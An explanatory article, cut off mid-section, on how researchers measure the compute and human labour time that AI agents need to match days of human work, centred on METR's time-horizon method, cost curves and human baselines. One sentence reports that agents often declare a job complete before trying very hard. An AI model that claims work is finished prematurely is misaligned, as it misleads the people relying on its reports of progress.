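# Measuring the Inference Compute a Model Needs to Match Days of Human Work

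## What it means for a model to match days of human work

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses while working on a task. More of it usually improves the result, and on some tasks a model with enough of it matches what a skilled person would produce in several working days. Researchers measure how much is enough by timing people on a task, running a model on the same task with increasing amounts of compute, and comparing the results. Companies want this number because they choose between paying staff and paying for computation, and forecasters want it because it helps them estimate when machines will take over long research and engineering projects.

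The question became practical during 2026. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. This claim is easy to misread because it does not specify whether the model ran for an hour or two weeks, or whether the run cost $50 or $50,000. MIT Technology Review remarked that people often misinterpret METR's best-known chart, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and much of the confusion comes from the word "match".

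### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. On its own, it produces one answer and stops. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. David Rein, a researcher at METR, described this process in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. The model receives its instructions and the current state of its environment, reasons about what to do, takes an action with one of its tools, and then repeats the cycle. On METR's longer tasks at that time, an agent took roughly 10 to 50 actions and reasoned at length before each one.

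The software that runs this loop is the harness (METR often calls it a "scaffold"). It gives the model its tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. Its design affects both the result and the compute used. In some of the harnesses that Rein described, models propose actions, review the proposals and then select the best, so a single step uses far more text than the action alone. In another experiment, METR (2026) set its harness to prompt agents to continue until they reached a large token limit, because agents often declare a job complete before trying very hard. A measurement of the compute a model needed therefore applies to the model and harness together.

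Researchers usually measure inference compute, also called test-time compute, by the tokens a model reads and writes or the dollars a provider charges for them, rather than by arithmetic operations. A budget is the most tokens, money or time that an agent or a person may spend on one task. METR's limit in 2025 was about 8 million tokens per task. Rein estimated that even a run on one of the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as a qualified person.

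Research tasks also require experiment compute, which is separate from the computation that runs the agent. For example, an agent trying to make a training program faster has to run the program to find out whether a change helped. Experiment compute made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs in METR's 2026 experiment.

### Human time, running time and compute

Suppose an agent completes a task that takes a programmer eight hours, which is the task's human time. The agent might finish in forty minutes and read and write five million tokens. These three quantities can change independently. Faster chips shorten the forty minutes without changing the number of tokens. Running ten copies of the agent at once and keeping the best result uses about ten times the tokens in about the same forty minutes. Neither change affects the human time, because it depends only on how long people take.

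A time horizon is a figure of the last kind. It is the time people need for tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the agent's passes and failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% version. METR's public list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the provider and the setup.

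Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026) on the limits of the method, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people (or a thousand parallel runs) could finish them in an hour. In these comparisons, "days of human work" means days of serial work.

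Running time can also exceed human time. In METR's 2026 experiment, agents could work for up to five days and spend up to $10,000 on speeding up the training of a small language model. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, equivalent to 16 to 24 hours of human labour by METR's very rough conversion. Saying that those agents "worked for five days" would be true but would overstate how much human work they matched.

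A time horizon does not fully specify the compute budget an agent should have, or the budget a person should have, and METR lists this among the method's limitations. Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for success rates to plateau, so that a larger budget would no longer raise the score noticeably. This works well if the agent reaches the plateau while it still costs far less than a person. But if it is still improving when its compute costs approach a person's salary, whether it "can do" a task depends on the spending limit.

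### Two score curves

The obvious repair is to record results at many levels of spending, for the agent and for the person alike. Tom Cunningham's July 2026 survey of capability metrics, published by METR, builds every measure out of two functions:

- s_A(x) is the score that the agent reaches after spending x.
- s_H(x) is the score that the human reaches after spending x.

The score can be anything for which more is better, such as the speedup of a program, the share of a set of tasks completed or the probability of completing one task. Spending can be measured in money, tokens or hours, but comparing a person with an agent requires a single unit. In practice this is dollars, calculated as hours times a wage for the person and tokens times a price for the agent. Cunningham would count every cost in x, including the compute used for experiments. He also thinks the person and the agent should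 know their budget in advance, since someone with a week approaches a problem differently from someone with a day, though it is unclear how large this effect is.

The inverse of the agent's curve, s_A⁻¹(s), is the least the agent must spend to reach the score s, and the inverse of the person's curve, s_H⁻¹(s), is the least the person must spend to reach it.

Neither curve is strictly necessary for ranking agents against each other. If an agent's curve flattens early, its score at any reasonable budget will do, and no one need hire a person at all. Cunningham's case for bringing people in is that human effort is a scale that readers understand and that might carry over to new work. If an agent's human equivalent were stable from task to task, a manager could predict its performance on an untried task merely by knowing how long the task takes a person. (That is a large "if".)

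Cunningham draws the agent's curve climbing steeply at small budgets and then flattening, while the person's curve starts lower and keeps climbing. He believes this fits most tasks today but could change. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains the shape by comparing the agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. Once the low branches are bare, further spending on the robot yields almost no more apples. Two runs of an agent therefore need not match the work of two people, since the second run goes back over branches the first has already cleared.

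Here is an invented example with that shape. The task has a score from 0 to 100, and the person earns $100 an hour.

| Score | Human time | Human spending | Agent spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 hours | $1,000 | $50 |
| 55 | 30 hours | $3,000 | $500 |
| 60 | 40 hours | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 62 | 45 hours | $4,500 | $20,000 |

The table supports at least four statements about how much human work this agent matches and for how much money: "$2,000 to match a 40-hour result", "30 human hours for $500", "a crossing near $4,160" and "a saving of about $2,500". They don't conflict, because each answers a different question.

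### Four meanings of "match"

**Agent cost at a fixed score.** A client who needs a job done to a set standard can compare the least that a person and an agent would each cost to reach it. If a person reaches a score of 60 in 40 hours, at a cost of s_H⁻¹(60) = $4,000, and the agent can reach the same score for s_A⁻¹(60) = $2,000, the agent costs half as much. Cunningham calls the ratio s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s) the human-relative cost.

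Quoting that quotient as a property of the agent would be misleading here, because it changes with the score. The agent is 20 times cheaper than the person at a score of 40, six times cheaper at 55, twice as cheap at 60, and more than four times as expensive at 62. The quotient would be constant only if the agent's cost were the same multiple of the person's at every score. Where the agent's curve is nearly flat, the dollar amount is also sensitive to small changes in the score. Suppose that between the last two rows the agent's score rises linearly with the logarithm of spending, so that s_A(x) = 60 + 2 log₁₀(x / 2,000). A score of 61 then costs about $6,300, about three times as much as a score of 60, so if the graders' scores are uncertain by a point, the cost is uncertain by a factor of about three. For a score that the agent never reaches, the measure has no finite value.

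**Human-equivalent effort at a fixed agent budget** is the amount of human labour needed to match the agent's score on that budget. Suppose the operator allows $500 per task and the agent scores 55. A person needs $3,000, or 30 hours of work, to reach the same score. In symbols, s_H⁻¹(s_A(500)) = $3,000.

This measure is the most closely related to the time horizon. In Cunningham's scheme, the time horizon reduces the comparison to pass or fail. Researchers choose a result that a person reached in a known time, run the agent at a fixed budget, and record whether it did at least as well. This discards much information, and Cunningham considers the continuous version far more statistically efficient. Researchers still have reasons to use pass or fail, since one timed human result is easier to obtain than a whole human curve, and some tasks give no partial credit.

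In this example, whether the agent matches 45 hours of human work also depends on its budget. The person scores 62 after 45 hours, which costs $4,500. With the same budget, the agent scores about 60.7 and falls short, but it reaches at least 62 with $20,000. A claim that the agent can do 45 hours of human work is therefore incomplete without stating the budget.

The measure can't give an exact number of hours once the agent's score exceeds every score a person has achieved in the time allowed. If the agent scored 70 and the longest baseline (a timed human attempt at the task) reached 62 after 45 hours, the most precise justified result would be "more than 45 hours".

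**The budget where the curves cross.** Give the agent and the person the same money, and ask who does better. METR's 2026 note on its optimisation experiment introduced the name "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which they achieve equal results and above which the person does better. Formally it is the largest x for which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x). In the example the agent is still ahead at $4,000, having reached 60 at half that price, while at $4,500 the person is at 62 and the agent is nowhere near. To place the crossing between those two budgets one has to fill in the curves. Keep the formula above for the agent and draw a straight line for the person, s_H(x) = 60 + (x − 4,000) / 250. The two are equal at about $4,160, where both score roughly 60.6. (Straight lines for both would put it at about $4,060, so the last digits deserve no respect.)

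A manager who must give the whole budget to either the agent or the person should pick the agent below $4,160 and the person above it. That amount pays for a little under 42 hours of the person's work. The budget at which the two perform equally doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is at smaller budgets, where it may be enormous.

The crossing here is fairly stable. If every agent score rose by a full point, the crossing would move only to about $4,420, because the person's curve is much steeper than the agent's where they meet. If the slopes were similar, a small error in either curve could move the crossing a long way. If the agent is never ahead at any positive budget, the expenditure horizon is zero, and if it is ahead at every budget, there is no finite crossing.

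**The largest saving over human labour.** The last measure subtracts what the agent costs from what a person would have charged for the same result, and looks for the budget where the difference is greatest:

saving = the maximum over x of [ s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x ]

At a spend of $50, the agent does $1,000 worth of human work, which saves $950. The saving rises to $2,500 at $500 and falls to $2,000 at $2,000. At $20,000, the buyer loses $15,500. Interpolating between the rows as before, the largest saving is about $2,540, at a spend of roughly $720. Beyond that, each additional point of score costs more from the agent than from a person, who costs $200 a point in this part of the table, so a sensible manager would stop the agent there and hand the work to a person.

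Unlike the other three measures, the saving allows for a handover from the agent to a person. If the person can carry on from the agent's work just as they would from their own, a score of 62 costs about $1,960: $720 for the agent and $1,240 for about twelve hours of the person's time. The person alone would have charged $4,500, and the agent alone $20,000. This calculation assumes that proportional returns to human labour stay the same after an agent has worked on the problem. METR states that assumption explicitly, and it is built into the orchard model. If the person had to spend two days working out what the agent did, much of the saving would be lost. METR thinks the saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the expenditure horizon does, but prefers the expenditure horizon because it is easier to describe and estimate. Calculating the saving also requires a human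 price for the agent's result, which is a problem, as it is for human-equivalent effort, when the agent does better than any person has.

All four measures compare amounts of money at equal results, so it doesn't matter whether a point at the top of the scale is worth more than a point at the bottom. This is useful when the score is a probability of success, since going from 95% to 100% can matter far more to a user than going from 40% to 45%. Restating the scores as orders of magnitude of error would change the measures only slightly, because of interpolation between measurements.

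### When the agent is better at every budget

The curves in the example cross because the agent's progress slows as it spends more. Suppose instead that a later agent reaches every score at half the person's cost. The curves never meet, so the expenditure horizon has no finite value. The saving has no maximum either, because it grows with the size of the job, from $500 when a person would charge $1,000 to $50,000 when a person would charge $100,000. Human-equivalent effort can still be measured, but only up to the longest time for which there is a human baseline. Interpreting a $4,000 run would require an 80-hour baseline, and a $40,000 run would require one of 800 hours.

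The human-relative cost is much more robust. It is 2 at every score, and would still be meaningful if the agent improved again and the figure rose to 5. Cunningham singles it out for this reason among the measures that use a human comparison. It still needs a score that a person has reached at a known cost.

METR expects the crossing to disappear at some point. It proposes that researchers then describe agents directly by what they achieve per dollar, for instance the cost of each further 1% gain in efficiency. METR adds that if the crossing disappeared across all the work that goes into frontier AI research, that would already count as automated AI research and development under many current definitions, including those in many AI companies' safety policies.

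## Measuring how long the task takes a human

All of these comparisons require knowing how long the task takes a human. Researchers measure this by hiring people and timing them on the task. The result can easily change by a factor of two depending on whom they hire, how they account for people who fail and which hours they count. For tasks that last several days, researchers often can't afford to time anyone and rely on an expert's guess instead.

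### Running a baseline

The first step is to recruit people who already have the skills the task requires. If someone has to learn GPU programming along the way, the measured time includes the learning as well as the task. The contractors whom Kwa and colleagues timed are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average.

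The researchers then give each person what the agent gets. In METR's setup, people and agents share the written instructions, a field for the solution and a function that scores it (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). People should also have the same tools as the agent and, like the agent, no outside help, because a contractor who can phone the task's author has an easier job.

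METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as possible, but their effort also depends on how they are paid. A flat hourly rate gives them no reason to hurry, while paying only for a passing solution gives them a good reason to drop a hard task on the second day. A sensible contract combines an hourly rate, which makes a long attempt worth starting, with a bonus for passing that shrinks as the hours add up. These incentives matter more as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR has played down its human success rates because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks, and disagrees with that decision.

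Timing starts when a person opens the instructions and ends when they submit a solution, and the scoring function determines whether the attempt passed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. About four people typically attempted each of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite.

Some tasks are never complete, since a program can always be made a little faster. For these, researchers can fix the time and record the score, as in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks in METR's suite. Each task has a rating of eight hours, and Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. That average directly gives a point on the human score curve s_H at a spend of eight hours' wages. Fixing the time also avoids having to decide how to count people who never finish.

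### Combining the times

Where people do finish, METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean. For n times, this is the nth root of their product:

human time = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose three people pass a task after 5, 8 and 25 hours. The product is 1,000, and its cube root is 10, so the task's human time is 10 hours. The ordinary average would be 12.7 hours.

Working times tend to differ by ratios. One person may get stuck on an installation problem and take three times as long as everyone else, but no time can fall below zero, so the distribution has a long tail at the slow end. If the slowest of the three had needed 50 hours instead of 25, the ordinary average would have risen to 21 hours, but the geometric mean would have risen only to 12.6. Taking a geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the times. This also suits the curve that researchers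 later fit to an agent's passes and failures, which uses the logarithm of human time.

However, a company that commissioned this job many times from people like these would pay for an average of 12.7 hours per job, or about $1,270 at $100 an hour, whereas the geometric mean gives $1,000. Multiplying METR's human times by a wage therefore underestimates the average cost somewhat, and the gap grows as people's times vary more.

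Three attempts also give an imprecise estimate. In this example, the standard deviation of the logarithms corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 between people. The standard error of their mean corresponds to a factor of about 1.6, so if the estimate is ten hours, the true value could easily be six or sixteen.

### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes a person can depend heavily on how well they know the code. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers on a small set of issues from METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. Agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

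If that ratio held for longer work, a job that takes a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer somewhere between two and eight. It probably doesn't hold, because getting to know a codebase is closer to a fixed cost. Three hours of reading before a 30-minute repair makes the job seven times as long, while the same three hours before a 40-hour project add less than 8%. (Long projects may also need knowledge that takes weeks to acquire, so the penalty is unlikely to shrink quite that fast.)

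The same effect can distort a trend. Annotators for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to open-source software, estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the codebase. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) pointed out that leaving out this familiarisation time lowers the estimates proportionally more for short tasks than for long ones. Short repairs therefore look too short compared with the times of METR's contractors, and the estimated human time rises too steeply from the easiest tasks to the hardest. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They think the annotators' estimates may explain the difference. An error of the same percentage on every task would not have changed the doubling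 time.

The people timed should be the ones who would otherwise do the work. Contractor times are appropriate for a company choosing between an agent and a freelancer, but they make the agent look more capable than it is to an AI company whose engineers already know the code and would finish sooner. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours, and thinks its human times probably overstate what an expert would need in their day-to-day job. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, which should make the gap between contractors and experts smaller than it was on the repository jobs, though contractors still start with less context than a professional at work.

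### People who fail or give up

Researchers who average only the times of successful attempts discard a lot of data. Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. Only 286 of those attempts (51%) succeeded, compared with 95% on a set of tasks that take a few seconds each. People who succeed at a hard task are disproportionately those who work quickly or happened to try the right approach early, so their times underestimate how long a typical contractor would need.

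Suppose two more people had tried the task in the example and given up after 12 and 20 hours. There are several defensible answers:

- Ignoring them leaves the human time at 10 hours.
- If both would have succeeded eventually, their times are lower bounds, and the geometric mean of all five is at least 11.9 hours.
- An employer who paid all five would have bought 70 hours of labour and received three working solutions, at 23.3 hours each.

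The last figure belongs in a cost comparison if the employer would pay for failed attempts. The lower bounds make sense for people who ran out of time or patience, but they are not very informative for someone who confidently submitted a wrong answer after two hours. That person might have fixed the error in ten minutes or might never have noticed it.

Human success rates can also set the standard for agents. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which an agent is more reliable than the people METR timed, instead of the longest on which it succeeds 50% of the time. People also fail more often on long tasks, so this standard gets easier as tasks lengthen. The resulting horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post argues that a comparison with imperfect human data reflects progress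 better than a fixed threshold does. But if contractors gave up on long tasks because the pay was poor, their success rate reflects the pay as much as the difficulty of the work. Finding out which figure to believe would require timing people on long tasks with proper incentives.

### Which hours to count

Suppose a researcher spends an hour changing a training script, starts a run that takes 14 hours overnight, and spends another hour on the results. The task takes two hours of labour and 16 hours of elapsed time. Labour is the better measure of difficulty, since a slow training run doesn't make the job any harder and an agent would have to wait for it too. The employer pays wages for the two hours of labour, and also for the waiting if the researcher can't do anything else in the meantime. The computation is a separate expense. Elapsed time matters for meeting a deadline.

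METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) counts labour this way. Participants in this pilot had eight hours of "active human time" to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from one of two randomly assigned AI models. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to reach the performance that those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

That result also shows a problem with baselines in which people may use AI. The same speedup would count as eight hours of human work with one assistant and 4.4 with the other, even though the task is the same. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the time-horizon method to another machine learning benchmark, notes that METR allowed people to use language models on the RE-Bench tasks. Its own standard is a median AI researcher working without any AI, which makes human times longer and so gives the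 same agent a longer horizon. Either rule is workable, but a baseline with AI assistance needs a date and the name of the assistant, and it will become outdated.

Even labour hours are hard to assign to a task when people work on several at once. METR (2026) reported in a February progress update that many developers now use agents on multiple tasks concurrently, which makes it harder to measure how long each task takes. If someone supervises three jobs over six hours without recording when they worked on each, we can't tell how much of that time each job took. A baseline study should give each person one task and require them to log their breaks.

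"Days of human work" can also span different amounts of calendar time. Forty hours is one week for a full-time employee but four weeks for a contractor who works ten hours a week. Kwa and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting a month as 167 working hours. When a team does the work, its total hours don't establish how long one person would take, so someone has to be timed doing the task alone. If five people finish a project in two eight-hour days, they have worked a total of 80 hours, but one person might have needed only 60 because there was no one to coordinate with, or 120 because they had to learn what the other four already knew.

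Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that this matters more as projects grow. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job can be divided, but awkwardly. A month-long software project divides fairly well, and several people working in parallel would usually finish it sooner than one person. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better proxy for a task's intrinsic difficulty than one person's working time. It might be, but the cost comparisons still require total labour, because the wage bill depends on the number of people as well as the calendar time. One person's time also remains the natural baseline for the serial labour that a time horizon is supposed to represent.

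### When timing people costs too much

At $100 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task cost $16,000. If half of them fail, the researchers get only two usable completion times. Thirty such tasks would cost $480,000 before any bonuses, and people with the right skills would have to be available for a total of 120 weeks. For longer tasks, researchers therefore mostly use substitutes for timing people directly.

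Researchers usually rely on an expert's estimate. The expert reads the task, perhaps breaks it into parts, and judges how long a competent person would need. Researchers can check the expert's accuracy by slipping in some tasks that other people have already been timed on. If the estimates for those tasks come out 30% low, the researchers can raise the rest accordingly, though they would usually be applying a correction from tasks that take a few hours to tasks that take a few weeks.

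METR also uses completion times from quality-assurance runs, in which someone does a task to check that it works. These times are measured rather than estimated, but each generally comes from one person, who may know more about the task or care less about speed than a contractor would.

A language model can also supply the estimates, as in the WeirdML analysis. This costs almost nothing and lets researchers rate hundreds of tasks consistently. But the estimates could be circular, because a model may rate a task as long partly because it is hard for models. Researchers would then find a clear relationship between "human time" and agents' failures without any human having done the work. Timing people on even a small random sample of the tasks would help to rule this out.

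METR's results already depend heavily on estimated human times. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used estimates for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. Nguyen and Fithian report that the share is 29%, or about 66 tasks, in the later suite of 228, because METR could not obtain valid human times for those tasks, for example where too few people succeeded. Many of them are long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the suite, reports that only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. The previous version had 14 such tasks, six of them with measured times. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks for the new suite.

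Only some of those 31 tasks take more than 16 hours, and the longest takes about 30. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the timed evidence runs out at about the point where "days of human work" begins.

The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 adds tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates. The finding that GPT-6 Astra can complete about a week of human work therefore rests mainly on tasks that experts think would take a week. The finding could still be right, and an estimate that is off by 50% would hardly change the general picture, but such estimates are a different kind of evidence from timing five contractors who each spend a week on the job. The same applies to METR's conversion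 of small gains in training speed into human hours, and to the weeks of work attributed to the largest jobs in the programming benchmark MirrorCode.

Benchmarks can agree with each other and still be wrong, because their annotators may make the same mistakes. In a discussion published by Transformer, one critic of METR's chart objected that many of the time horizons from other fields also rest on annotators' guesses. For example, annotators on different benchmarks may all underestimate the time lost to dull technical problems.

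### How errors in human time affect the results

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November 2026, quantifies several of these problems. METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known. The reanalysis instead carries the uncertainty in those times through to the time horizons and their doubling time, including the uncertainty from having few attempts, from failed attempts and from tasks on which nobody succeeded.

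The growth rate holds up well. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less secure:

| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons | A 10-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|
| Include their uncertainty | Confidence intervals 14% wider | Still about 10 hours, less certain |
| Take failed attempts into account | 28–47% longer | 12.8 to 14.7 hours |
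| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 23 hours or 4.3 hours |

The last row tests what would happen if METR's contractors were consistently slow or fast, and the error in either direction could well be smaller. But it doesn't cover a change in the kind of person doing the task. Maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on METR's repository jobs, far outside a factor of 2.3.

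The doubling time is so stable because a constant error cancels out. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, last year's horizon and this year's are both 2.3 times too long, and the ratio between them is correct. An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but the available data could not test this.

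If the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 20 months, it has doubled four times, or once every five months. But if the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as the people who did the 1-hour tasks, someone of the same ability as the 1-hour group would have needed 32 hours. Measured against people of that ability, the horizon doubled five times, or once every four months. A forecaster who extrapolated the measured trend would therefore expect agents to become able to complete long projects later than they will.

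ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. Knowing who attempted which task would settle the question for tasks of up to a few hours, where METR timed most of the people. It would help much less above eight hours, because 26 of the 31 tasks that long in the 228-task suite have no measured time. The doubling time there depends on whether the bias in the experts' guesses changes as tasks get longer. The true doubling time is longer than the published one if they increasingly overestimate long tasks, and shorter if they increasingly underestimate them.

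## Estimating a time horizon from passes and failures

Once every task has a human time, a simple statistical model can convert an agent's passes and failures into a time horizon. Kwa and colleagues adapted the model from educational testing, where the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. Examiners normally estimate a question's difficulty from how many students get it right. Kwa and colleagues instead base a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so they can state an agent's ability in hours.

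### From runs to a curve

METR first runs the agent on a small development set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent several times on every task in the main suite, because an agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six.

Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold, usually the same target that the human contractors were trying to reach. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which gives the probability p of passing a task whose human time is t:

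p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by e^(−b). METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, so its slopes are 1.44 times as large, but the curve is the same.

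The fitted h and b are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of four therefore counts as two tasks.

To get a confidence interval, METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimated horizon might have differed if the suite had contained different tasks of the same general kind.

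### A worked case

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For a 40-hour task, log₂(16 / 40) is −1.32. Multiplying by the slope gives −0.79, so the agent's predicted chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |
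| 160 hours | 12% |

The 80% horizon is the human time at which the odds of success are four to one. That requires b × log₂(h / t) to equal ln 4, which is 1.386, so the task has to be 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours. The answer is about 3.2 hours. For any success rate q, the formula is:

horizon at q = h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / b)

The slope in this example is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and here the ratio is five. In their data, the two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

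For a buyer who needs 99% reliability, the formula gives this agent a much shorter horizon of just under five minutes, but that figure shouldn't be trusted. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If runs were independent, an agent's runs on a task should all agree about 60% of the time, but they all agreed 83% of the time. Six runs of one task therefore give much less information than one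 run of each of six tasks, and an agent that has failed a two-day job once will often fail it again.

### Successive suites and doubling times

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

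In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2. METR released its second suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring function had errors.

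| Tasks in suite | Models released | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 2019–2025 | 207 days (166–240) |
| 170 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) |
| 228 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) |
| 170 | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| 228 | Since 2024 | 89 days |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. METR also switched to new software for running the agents, which had a smaller effect overall, though not a negligible one for every model. On identical tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, a difference well within the error bars.

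The larger suite narrowed the intervals for a while. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end was 2.3 times the estimate, compared with 4.4 times under the old suite. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take this more than twofold increase literally, because the suite was nearly saturated and could barely distinguish agents at that level.

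In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported its horizon only as "at least 16 hours", again with a wide interval. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title ends with "and are getting harder to measure", uses longer tasks. According to Faisal, the horizon is now about a work week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. This doubling time can't be fairly compared with earlier estimates, because the task suites differ and the result depends heavily on the year in which the trend line starts. It is much shorter than the seven months in the original paper, but slightly longer than the 89 days METR had already measured for models since 2024.

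### Does the method guarantee an exponential?

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that the exponential trend in time horizons follows almost automatically from the method. The post replaces the results on individual tasks with each model's overall accuracy, assumes a constant slope of 0.7, and still recovers a steady exponential trend. In a reply, a METR employee (speaking personally) fitted a deliberately silly alternative curve and also got an exponential. The employee attributes this to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take, and to models' raw scores on them rising at a roughly steady rate.

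There are nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. If tasks were spread evenly across them, each doubling would hold about 6% of the tasks, so an agent that gained six percentage points of accuracy would double its horizon. Another commenter gave actual scores that fit this pattern well. Opus 4.5 scored about 75%, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, and Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly double GPT-5's and triple o3's.

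The method does not force scores to keep rising, and a year without progress would show up as a flat line. But measuring in human time turns steady gains in accuracy into exponential growth. How impressive that growth is depends on whether each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by about the same amount.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

Answering this requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't assume the answer. Nguyen and Fithian estimated one in October 2026 from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They started from a version of METR's curve in which all models share one slope, because it predicted better than separate slopes. In both versions, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They then relaxed this assumption in two ways.

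Their first model replaces the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The spline can be steep in some places and flat in others, but they don't let it slope downwards, so average difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. All 26 AI models share the same spline.

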